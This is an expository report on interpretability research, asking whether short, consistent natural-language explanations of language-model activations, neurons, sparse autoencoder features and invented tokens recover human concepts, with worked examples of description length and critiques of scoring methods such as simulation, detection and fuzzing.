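# Do short, consistent explanations of a language model's internals recover human concepts?

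## What a latent concept is, and what it means to explain one briefly

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next piece. People can read its input and output, but the steps in between are arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers represent. Several newer methods produce a short description, in ordinary words, of one such list, of a word that researchers have added to the model's vocabulary, or of the rule behind a set of the model's judgments. Each method searches through many possible descriptions and keeps one that scores well for accuracy, brevity or agreement with other descriptions. Researchers hope this description matches a concept people would recognise, but it could instead be a by-product of the search, and a good score alone does not show which it is.

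### From text to activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A large matrix holds a column of *d* numbers for each token, called its embedding. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) put *d* in the hundreds for small models and in the tens of thousands for large ones.

The embedding then enters a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at one position. Both parts add their output to the list they received, and the running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

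$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and $h_\ell$ the total after layer $\ell$. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. After the last layer, another matrix turns the final list into probabilities for the next token.

The word "bank" has the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank". Attention then adds information from the neighbouring word, so the activations at "bank" become different in the two phrases, and later layers can respond to one meaning and not the other. The activations are lists of numbers that encode this distinction, but nobody can find it just by looking at them. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. An individual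 number in the list, such as the 512th, therefore has no meaning of its own.

### Concepts as directions or patterns

A common proposal is that a concept is a direction in this space, given by a fixed list of numbers $v$ of the same length as the activation $h$. Multiplying $v$ and $h$ entry by entry and adding up the products measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ should push the model's output towards the concept. The idea draws heavily on word embeddings, in which "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman".

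Language models often represent concepts as directions, but not always, so "pattern" is the safer word. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list directions for sentiment, truthfulness, and the latitude and longitude of places, but also days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that every feature is a direction "almost certainly false" for this type of network, though it says directions approximate many features well.

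Researchers also disagree about which units to search for patterns. A single MLP neuron often responds to things that seem unrelated, so many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders. These are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give just as sparse a description as those dictionaries do.

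Researchers disagree about what counts as a concept. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts and need not have a natural human description. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, include human understanding in the definition. This narrower definition settles much of the question of whether models have human concepts before anyone runs an experiment, so the wider one is more useful here. In this report, a latent concept is a distinction that a model represents internally and uses, whether or not humans have a word for it.

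A model can represent a property without using it. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, may recover some property of the text almost perfectly while the later layers ignore it. Lee and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state whether each claim about a representation concerns what the model represents or what it uses.

### The general form of the search

An invented word is convenient to study because researchers know exactly where its meaning is stored. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new token to Gemma, an open model from Google, and froze everything else. They appended the request "give me a … answer" to ordinary questions, with the new token in the gap, and paired these questions with one-sentence replies. They then trained the token's embedding, a list of *d* numbers, until the request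 produced such replies. That list contains the word's entire learned meaning, and an explanation of the word describes in English what the list does.

Finding one takes a set $\mathcal{E}$ of candidate explanations, a score $A(e)$ for the accuracy of a candidate $e$, a measure $L(e)$ of its length, and some procedure for looking. In general terms the search aims at

$$\hat{e} = \arg\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; A(e) - \lambda L(e)$$

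where $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy one extra unit of length must buy. Many methods replace the second term with a plain cap, such as "one word" or "one paragraph". One principled choice puts both terms in the same currency, bits, and minimises the description length, which is the cost of writing the explanation plus the cost of correcting its errors. Other methods add a requirement of joint consistency and score a whole set of explanations or labels by how well they fit together.

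For the invented word, the candidates might be single English words. The experimenter searches for them by prompting Gemma for synonyms, then scores each one by substituting it for the new token and checking whether the replies are still short. One synonym Gemma produced was "lack", and asking for "a lack answer" does shorten the replies considerably.

The same form covers methods that look quite different. In a natural language autoencoder, for example, one model turns an activation into text and a second model rebuilds the activation from that text. The candidates are texts, accuracy is the quality of the rebuilt activation, and reinforcement learning is the search method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that this objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related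 in meaning to the activation. They rely on the starting point of training and a penalty term to keep the text readable and related in meaning.

Without a limit on length, an explanation could simply list the reply that each question gets. Such a list may be accurate on the cases tested without showing what they have in common. A limit forces the explanation to generalise, but the generalisation may not be one that people make.

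### Two expectations about what the search will find

People want these explanations partly to control models and partly to audit them. A developer who could read a one-sentence description of what a model represents internally might catch a dangerous tendency before it showed up in the model's behaviour. How well this can work depends on how closely the model's concepts resemble ours.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect machine concepts to resemble human ones poorly. They describe the concepts people have and the concepts machines have as two overlapping sets, H and M, and suspect that even the concepts in the overlap would differ on close inspection. Their position paper takes this as a premise and doesn't try to prove it, but they do give examples. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised top players with move 37 against Lee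 Sedol, and they say the general idea behind the move is still not understood. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters. I think the chess case, like any such example, counts both for and against their view, because the concepts were foreign to the grandmasters but the grandmasters learned them.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim conclude from this premise that interpretability needs new words, because people tend to assume that a familiar label has its familiar meaning. When OpenAI researchers found a single unit whose value tracked the sentiment of sentences, they called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it only partly overlaps with the human notion. They also made a new word themselves. They had Gemma grade its own answers, then trained a new token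 on the contrast between the best-graded and worst-graded ones, so that the token stood for "good" as Gemma judges it. Using the token to request "extremely" good answers produced effusive prose, with an average grade of 3.8 out of 5. Requests for "extremely not" good answers averaged 3.2, and the printed example is a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu. The gap is modest, and Gemma gives 4s very often, but the refusal is informative because the answers Gemma graded lowest were often refusals.

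One objection they consider is that scale will close the gap, since larger models keep getting better at human tasks. They answer that the gap should widen, because models superhuman at a task will have concepts people lack. Another objection is that existing words are enough, because a longer description can always replace a missing word. They allow that such a description may exist for any concept, but say it could be "long and cumbersome". The dispute is then about the length of English descriptions of machine concepts, which can be measured, rather than whether those descriptions exist.

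The opposing hope is that models already have human concepts, because they learned from human text, and that we only need to elicit them. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) formalizes this hope. If hidden variables $z_1, \dots, z_n$, such as tense, topic and sentiment, generate all text, then a model trained to predict the next token learns representations that are approximately a linear mixture of the terms $\log p(z_i \mid x)$, the log-probabilities of each variable's values given the text $x$ so far. In principle, one could unmix these terms to recover the concepts. But the paper defines the hidden variables as human-interpretable. Its result therefore supports the claim that a model learns the variables behind its text, but doesn't establish whether people have names for them.

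OthelloGPT, a model trained on move lists from the board game Othello, falls between the two expectations. Lee and colleagues report that linear probes for whether a square holds a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" or "your stone", relative to the player whose turn it is, reached 99%. The model's distinction had a good two-word description in English, though people first tried a different one.

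### What "recovering a human concept" can mean

If a search returns a short explanation with a high score, the claim that the explanation has recovered a human concept could still mean any of three things, and each requires different evidence.

It could mean that the explanation picks out the same cases as a human concept. Feldhus and Kopf describe tests for this, which check whether a feature responds to everything its description covers and to nothing else. But different concepts can pick out the same cases in a test set. One-sentence replies are also short and usually blunt, so the training examples for the invented word fit "single-sentence", "brief" and "curt" about equally well. Telling these concepts apart requires cases that fit some of them but not others, such as a sentence that runs for a page.

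It could mean that a person who reads the explanation can predict what the model will do. Barez and colleagues measure this as a difference:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

By this standard, "lack" looks like a failure. Few people told to expect "a lack answer" would foresee a tiramisu recipe of only a few words. But studies with human readers are expensive, so researchers often use a language model as the reader. That may change the result, because Gemma responds to "lack" as if it meant something like brevity. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which describes a library of more than 33,000 machine-labelled concepts, warns that a model may give a fluent name to a statistical pattern that matches no concept people recognise, and that a second model, judging from the same evidence,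 may call the name coherent.

Or it could mean that the explanation names what the model actually uses. Evidence for this has to come from intervention. Barez and colleagues ask how much of a behaviour disappears when one disables the relevant internal component (necessity), and how much remains when one disables everything else (sufficiency). Replacing "lack" with the invented word is also an intervention, but on the input. It shows that both words shorten replies, but comparing outputs can't reveal whether they do so through different internal mechanisms.

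In practice, an explanation can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another, so a paper that reports success in one has not shown it in the others. A probe can match a human concept case by case while reading information that the model never uses. "Lack" has a real effect on the model but would mislead most readers.

### A test for artefacts

An explanation is at least partly an artefact of the search when its content comes from the starting point, random seed, budget or scoring rule rather than from the model under study. The basic test is to rerun the search with a different starting point, seed or budget. If the explanation changes but its score stays the same, the change came from the search, since the score does not favour either version. If the score also drops, it is more likely that the search went badly in one run, and it makes sense to keep the higher-scoring explanation.

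Barez and colleagues provide measures for both halves of this test. To measure agreement between runs, they repeat the method under several random seeds, compare the findings of every pair of runs, and average the similarities. To measure how steady the score is, they divide the gap between its best and worst values across settings by its mean. A steady score combined with low agreement between the findings indicates an artefact, even though the score would be reassuring on its own. When explanations are in words, comparing the strings would treat "brief" and "short" as different explanations, so it is better to compare the cases that two explanations cover, or the predictions that readers draw from them.

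The synonyms a model gives for an invented word may reflect where that word's training started. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also trained a token for short replies, starting its embedding from that of the word "accurate". Gemma's synonyms for the trained token were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". These look close in meaning to the starting word, yet "precise" closed 48% of the gap in length between Gemma's normal replies and the short training examples. Training the token again from an unrelated word would show whether "precise" came from the concept or from the starting word.

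Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because every run may share the same bias. For example, the same language model may have written all the candidates, and Feldhus and Kopf warn that descriptions depend heavily on the choice of that model and on its prompt. Failing does not prove each explanation false. A model may represent one concept in several places and in several ways, so two runs could return different explanations that are both correct. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where finding one direction that controls the behaviour does not rule out others. Failing does show that the explanation is not identifiable, meaning that several explanations are equally good given the data and the scoring rule, and the score gives no reason to present one of them as the model's concept.

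## How the length and accuracy of an explanation are measured

A poor measure of length or accuracy can lead a search towards explanations that the model's behaviour does not support.

### Length and errors in the same unit

Suppose a model has judged, for each of 200 sentences, whether an invented word applies to it. A sender wants to pass these judgments on to a receiver who has the sentences but not the answers. She could spend one bit on each yes or no, 200 bits in all. Alternatively, she could send a definition of the word, let the receiver apply it to every sentence, and then correct the cases it gets wrong. A definition with its corrections costs

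$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $H$ is the definition, $D$ is the set of judgments, $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to write the definition, and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number of bits needed to correct its errors. This is a two-part code. The minimum description length principle recommends the definition with the lowest total.

To correct $k$ errors, the sender first states how many there are. The number can be anything from 0 to 200, so this takes $\log_2 201 \approx 7.65$ bits. She then states which of the 200 judgments are wrong. There are $\binom{200}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ judgments out of 200, so

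$$L(D \mid H) = \log_2 201 + \log_2 \binom{200}{k}$$

For example, three definitions might be 20, 45 and 110 bits long and make 30, 6 and 0 errors, respectively. There are about $4.1 \times 10^{35}$ ways to place 30 errors, about $8.2 \times 10^{10}$ ways to place 6, and one way to place none. Taking logarithms gives the following lengths in bits.

| Definition | Writing it | Errors | Stating their number | Stating their positions | Total |
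|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | 30 | 7.65 | 118.30 | 146 |
| Medium | 45 | 6 | 7.65 | 36.26 | 89 |
| Long | 110 | 0 | 7.65 | 0 | 118 |

The medium definition has the lowest total of length plus corrections. It is 25 bits longer than the short one but saves 82 bits of corrections. The long definition is perfectly accurate, but it takes another 65 bits and saves only 36 more. This comparison sets λ to 1 in the general search formula, which means that one bit of length must save at least one bit of correction.

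The result depends on how much data there is. With 400 judgments and the same error rates, the medium definition makes 12 errors and takes 128 bits in total, while the long one takes 119 and is preferred. A definition's length stays the same as the data grows, so a long definition gives a smaller total once it prevents enough errors.

The rarity of "yes" also matters. If only 20 of the 200 judgments are "yes", the sender can skip the definition and list their positions in 98 bits. Using the short or long definition then takes more bits than the list, and using the medium one takes only 9 fewer. Many units inside language models respond to a tiny fraction of text, so explaining such a unit has to take fewer bits than such a list, rather than just fewer than the full 200.

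Finally, suppose the sender and receiver already share a one-word name for the concept that the long definition spells out. Picking one word from a shared list of about 33,000 takes 15 bits, so the total drops from 118 bits to 23, and the concept that came second now ranks first by a wide margin. The judgments and the concept are the same as before, so the ranking depends on the shared vocabulary as well as on the model.

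If the receiver doesn't know the word, the sender must define it first, which takes 110 bits plus 15 for the name. The first use is then longer than the plain definition, but each later use takes 15 bits instead of 110. This is one way to understand Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim's case for inventing new words. A concept with a long English description may be worth naming if people will need it often.

### Measuring length in practice

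Few researchers measure an explanation's length in bits. Many prompt a language model for a "short" or "concise" description and leave length out of the score. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced several widely used accuracy scores in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They acknowledged that the scores then in use ignored length, although they thought shorter descriptions were generally more useful. Prompting for a short description in effect sets a rough cap on length, with the length penalty λ at zero below it. Ranking candidates by score therefore doesn't favor a five-word description over an equally accurate one of twenty-five words.

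Counting words or characters is an easy but crude way to measure an explanation's length. "Animal" and "marsupial" are both one word, though "marsupial" is much rarer and more specific. A better measure accounts for how predictable the wording is. If sender and receiver share a model that gives a sentence probability $p$, standard compression methods can encode that sentence in almost exactly $-\log_2 p$ bits. A phrase with probability 1/1024 takes 10 bits, however many letters it has.

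Achille, Ver Steeg and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding*, took these probabilities from a language model. They were describing images and sentences rather than activations, but the method carries over. For a sample $x$ and a cap $C$, they look for the description

$$h^*_x(C) = \arg\min_{h} \; -\log p(x \mid h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\log p_{\text{code}}(h) \le C$$

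The method minimises the code length of the data given the description, while capping the code length of the description itself. Searching every possible sentence is infeasible, so in practice the method samples descriptions from a language model and averages over them.

Raising the cap step by step shows how much each extra bit improves the fit. For example, take photographs of two red Italian cars. Very short descriptions, such as "a red car", fit both equally well. At a cap of 36, the best separate descriptions are "Red Fiat 500 car" and "A Ferrari", while the best shared one, "Italian car brand", fits each car less well than its separate description. Achille and colleagues measure how different two items are by adding up this gap in fit over a range of caps. On standard tests of sentence similarity, their measure matched human ratings better than any other method not trained on such ratings,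 but the match got worse when they included longer descriptions. This is some evidence that short descriptions capture the distinctions people care about, though the candidates were all English sentences, which already favored human concepts.

The same curve can be drawn for the 200 judgments. Capping the definition's length at 20 to 44 bits leaves 126 bits of corrections, a cap of 45 to 109 leaves 44, and a cap of 110 or more leaves 8. The large drop comes at 45 bits because that is enough for a definition that captures most of the pattern. When the descriptions are computer programs, mathematicians call this curve the Kolmogorov structure function.

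Measuring length by probability under a language model has its own bias toward stock phrases, which take fewer bits than unusual ones. "Words related to various topics" would take few bits and explain almost nothing, whereas a precise description in an unfamiliar notation could have few characters but take many bits because it is very improbable under the model. Of two explanations, the one with fewer characters can therefore take more bits.

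### A restricted language for explanations

Restricting the language that explanations are written in can also keep them short. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a small formal language for describing the features of sparse autoencoders, which are the entries in the learned dictionary. They looked through thousands of features by hand and added a construct to the language whenever a pattern kept recurring.

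The language has three basic elements. A *symbol* matches an exact string, such as "color". A *lexeme* matches any form of a word, so the lexeme "color" also covers "colors" and "coloring". A *field* matches members of a category, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue". A description can combine these elements in sequence, list alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict the whole pattern to a context such as politics. For a feature that responds to times followed by "p.m.", the description is `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

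Boggust and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe features in this language and, using two standard prompts, in ordinary English, then judge how well each description fitted its feature. They used 100 features per layer from GPT-2 Small and from two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. They report that the restricted language was as accurate as English, but the statistical support is uneven. Its scores for clarity, which measures whether text written to fit the description activates the feature, were within their 5% margin of English for all three sets of features. For detection, which measures whether the description picks out text that activates the feature, they could show this only for GPT-2.

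The gains in brevity are clearer. The median restricted description was 41 characters long, compared with 55 and 139 for the two English prompts. One English description of a feature that responds to the string "54" ran to more than a hundred characters and speculated about years and events. The restricted description of the same feature was `[:symbol 54:]`.

They also ran something close to the basic test for artefacts of the search. For a sample of GPT-2 features, they generated five descriptions of each feature, each from a different random sample of text that activates it. The descriptions matched exactly in 33.6% of cases with the restricted language, 12.2% with the English prompt that gave shorter answers, and none with the other English prompt. The restricted language improved consistency, but most descriptions still changed with the sample. Exact matching is a strict standard, since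 one run may produce "fruit" and another "fruit" or "Fruit" for the same pattern. But a smaller language also makes agreement more likely even when the shared answer is wrong.

For the user study, Boggust and colleagues recruited 24 AI experts from their own institution and picked 12 GPT-2 features that had accurate descriptions in both forms. Participants read a description, then wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. The researchers subtracted the feature's activation on the near miss from its strongest activation on the three phrases. Participants did as well or better with the restricted language on 9 of the 12 features.

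Extra detail and brevity could both mislead participants. One feature responded to forms of "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation. A participant relied on that remark and wrote a sentence that mentioned the phrase without anticipating anything, intending it as a near miss, but the feature still responded strongly. Many participants who were given only `[:field days of the week:]` wrote single words such as "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds to days within full sentences.

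People read the description and then tried to predict the model's behavior, so this is the kind of evidence needed to show that an explanation recovers a human concept in the predictive sense. But the study is small, and its English descriptions came from the prompt that produced the long ones. A plain English phrase of the same length might have worked just as well.

### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

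Accuracy is harder to measure than length, and the right test depends on what the explanation describes. Researchers can test a description of an invented word by replacing the word with the description and comparing the model's behaviour. They can test a description of a whole activation by measuring how much of the activation's variance a second model recovers from the text. A neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature gives one number for each token, so researchers usually test whether the description predicts when that number is high.

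A description of a feature can be too broad or too narrow. In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. A broad description has high recall, meaning it covers most of the text that activates the feature. A narrow one has high precision, meaning most of the text it covers activates the feature.

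*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows what happens when a score measures only one of these. It uses a hypothetical neuron that responds to pets, and six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column, intersection over union, is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either.

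| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the correct concept is "pet", a search that used only recall could return "animal" with a perfect score. A search that used only precision could do the same with "dog" or "cat".

A reliable score should fall when a description is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores for this. For units with known concepts, they randomly deleted half the correct labels to imitate a description that is too narrow. Separately, they added enough wrong labels to double the total, to imitate one that is too broad. Only five scores, including intersection over union and ordinary correlation, fell for more than 90% of the units in every version of the test. Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't make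 a score good, but several popular scores fail.

### Simulating activations

The approach that most later work builds on comes from OpenAI. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 first read excerpts that activated a neuron, with the strength of the activation at each token, and wrote a short description. Then, in a separate step, GPT-4 read only the description and some excerpts and guessed the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the guesses $\hat a_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

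$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they don't help predict it. Most scores were low. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached 0.8.

The choice of excerpts strongly affects the measured accuracy. Simulation takes a lot of compute, and a random sample of text may barely activate a neuron, so researchers usually mix the excerpts that activate it most with some random ones. This makes it hard to detect descriptions that are too broad. For example, a neuron might activate on "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop", but be described as responding to "the word 'stop'". The guesses based on this description would be right on the strongest excerpts,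 which all contain those phrases. The mistakes would show up in excerpts about stop signs and bus stops, which a handful of random excerpts will rarely include.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured this effect. When they made the labels too broad, correlation fell for more than 99% of units with uniformly sampled excerpts, but for only 60% with the usual mix. They also checked how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with uniform sampling and 0.66 with the mix. The formula was the same each time, so the choice of text caused the whole difference.

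Descriptions with high scores also had errors in practice. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether each neuron described by GPT-4 responded to all the text that fitted its description and to no other text. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. They also found that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the described concepts.

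### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues asked a language model simpler yes-or-no questions instead of having it guess numbers. In *detection*, the model reads a description of a feature and several excerpts, then decides which excerpts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the description.

One example is a feature for the tight end position in American football. In detection, the right answer is "yes" for an excerpt about the "tight end Rob Gronkowski" and "no" for one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, it is "yes" for the Gronkowski excerpt with "tight end" marked, and "no" for an excerpt about line coaches with only the word "about" marked. A description that names the right token but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to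 use both tests.

The usual score for each task is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of positives accepted} + \text{share of negatives rejected}\right)$$

Random guessing gives 0.5. Paulo and colleagues estimate that both tasks cost 5 to 30 times less than simulation with the same scoring model. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) puts the overall saving at about 150-fold when cheaper open models are used. These savings made it practical to describe and score millions of features.

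Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation, and they seem to match human ratings about as well as simulation or better. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against 700 excerpts and compared these ratings with each automatic score. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

They also tried a score that resembles the two-part code. They measured how much better a language model predicts an excerpt $x$ after reading the description $z$ than after reading a generic substitute $\tilde z$, $\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$, and checked whether the gain was larger for excerpts that activate the feature. The score's correlation with human ratings was only 0.34, possibly because it counts bits saved on the text, whereas the description is supposed to explain when the feature activates.

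Like recall, balanced accuracy favors broad descriptions, and more so when the feature is rare. If a feature responds to 1 excerpt in 10,000 and a description covers that excerpt and one other, half of what the description covers is wrong. Yet the description covers every positive and only 1 of the 9,999 negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.99995. A test with 100 random negatives would almost certainly show no error. EleutherAI suggested drawing negatives from text that activates similar features, because random text is a weak check on precision.

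The examples shown to the model that writes a description can make the description shorter or longer, and broader or narrower, even though the feature stays the same. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed much of the text that activated the feature more weakly. A test that also uses only the strongest activations will not detect this gap. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations improved the average scores, though some descriptions became too vague to mean anything.

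### How far the scores depend on the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined how much of a score depends on the explanation. The study used stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts sparse autoencoder features and their descriptions. In the true examples, which were excerpts that activated a feature, the software marked only the tokens with fairly strong activations. In the false examples, it placed as many marks as a typical true example had tokens with any activation. The false examples therefore had more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the true examples.

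A simple rule can exploit this by accepting an excerpt unless it has the number of marks used for false examples. Over 500 GPT-2 features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 without using the words of the explanation or the excerpt, while language models that read both reached 0.838. The rule must be given the number of marks in the false examples. A version that infers this number from the marks alone still beat the language models on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844, but the comparison was inconclusive on a small set of Gemma tests.

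The language models do not seem to have used this shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that true and false examples had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule dropped to chance, while the score of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the scoring models, hardly changed. So 0.838 may well reflect real reading, but it isn't proof, because the counting rule can score higher on the same test without reading anything.

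Simulation scores have a similar problem. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons from Bills and colleagues' release, GPT-4's guesses had an average correlation of 0.160. Chen calculated that knowing only the average activation of each excerpt would be enough to reach 0.288. Much of a simulation score may therefore reflect the ability to tell strong excerpts from random ones. A description that names the right topic deserves credit for this, but the score doesn't show that the description identifies the right words.

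Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats every rule that ignores the explanation, and no longer does so when the explanation is replaced with another feature's. Some scores pass this test. On ordinary web text, cut so that a word's position gave no useful information, a commercial decision model reached an average correlation of 0.331 using the real explanations and 0.013 using shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, reached 0.194 and 0.019. These explanations clearly carry information about their features, though the correlations are far from 1.

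Comparisons between methods may be more reliable than the scores themselves, since a shortcut that helps every method equally doesn't change their ranking. Chen found no evidence that published rankings are wrong, but the test was weak and failed to detect a shortcut that Chen had deliberately planted. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the choice of text, sampling method, explainer and prompt wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. Chen also cites two 2026 studies in which sparse autoencoders with random directions, or trained on models with random weights, scored close to normal ones, and a good score in such cases can't mean that training taught the model the concept.

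A low score is ambiguous too. *DECODE* (2026) points out that the explainer may have missed a clear pattern, or the feature may respond to a jumble of text that has no short description. In the second case, the low score may correctly indicate that the feature doesn't match a human concept.

A description of the text that activates a feature may also miss what the feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but they found no simple description of the text that activates it. They therefore also tested descriptions of a feature's effect on output, by strengthening the feature while the model wrote and measuring how much easier the resulting text made it to guess the description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) scored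 explanations by how well a language model could use them to predict the explained model's final answers. Both tests give more direct evidence of what a model uses than detection or fuzzing can.

### Testing on units whose meaning is known

One way to avoid these difficulties is to build a unit whose correct explanation is known in advance. *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) does this for SASC ("summarize and score"), a method that explains any function $f$ that turns text into a number.

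SASC first runs $f$ on a large number of three-word phrases and gives a language model 30 of the 50 that produce the highest values. The language model proposes five explanations. For each one it then writes ten sentences that fit the explanation and ten that don't, and SASC computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean } f(\text{fitting text}) - \text{mean } f(\text{other text})}{\sigma_f}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of $f$ over ordinary text. The explanation with the highest score wins.

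Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 functions they built around known phrases such as "related to math" or "sports". Each function gave higher values to text closer in meaning to its phrase. SASC found an equivalent explanation for 88% of the functions. This fell to 67% when the three-word phrases came from an unrelated collection of text, and to 68% with heavy noise in the function's values. Summarising the top phrases without scoring the candidate explanations gave 75%, 54% and 46% respectively, so scoring helped. Explanations with higher scores were also more likely to be right.

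Many of the failed explanations were too broad. SASC returned "language" for "ungrammatical" and "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory". Three-word phrases may be too short to show that a sentence is ungrammatical. The score, however, is biased toward explanations that are too narrow. It is a difference between averages, so it rewards text that produces very high values and has no penalty for leaving out text that produces moderate ones. An explanation that covers only the strongest part of a unit's range can therefore score higher than one that covers more of it. Oikarinen and colleagues found that a score of this type often does not fall when half the correct labels are missing.

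The success rate of 88% is encouraging, but Singh and colleagues built every function in the test from a short human description. The result therefore shows that the search can find a human concept when one exists, but not what it returns when none does. SASC always returns its best candidate, so a fluent phrase with a middling score could mean either that the phrase explains a concept badly or that there is no concept to explain.

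Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to units inside BERT, an older language model, and compared its explanations with ones people had written. SASC's explanation scored higher in 61% of cases. This is limited evidence that its explanations are better, because SASC chooses them by the same score, while the people were not trying to maximise it.

### Units with several meanings

All these methods give each unit one description, although many units respond to several unrelated things. A single description of such a unit must either leave some of them out or be too general to be informative. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each unit five descriptions.

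PRISM collects about 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations and sorts them into five groups by similarity of meaning. A language model then reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group and describes what they have in common. If the five descriptions are alike, the unit probably has one meaning, and if they differ, it probably has several. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM found that it responds to quantities and indefinite articles, among other things. In a small check with seven people and eight units, participants rated how varied each unit's meanings were, and their ratings mostly agreed with PRISM's measure.

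To score a description, PRISM has a language model write ten texts that fit it, then estimates the probability that such a text activates the unit more than a random text does, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, but the average over all five was 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 for the single descriptions from Bills and colleagues' method. For features from Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders, even the best of five reached only 0.54, below the 0.58 of a rival method.

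Taking the best of five scores overstates the improvement, because the highest of several noisy scores will tend to be above average even if every description is equally good. If five independent scores follow a bell curve, the highest is on average more than one standard deviation above the mean. A fairer test would give the rival method five attempts too. PRISM's score also tends to be higher for narrow descriptions, according to tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, and each of the five is narrow because it covers only one group of excerpts. For a unit with several meanings, the test should measure how well the five descriptions together predict its behaviour, which neither the best score nor the average does.

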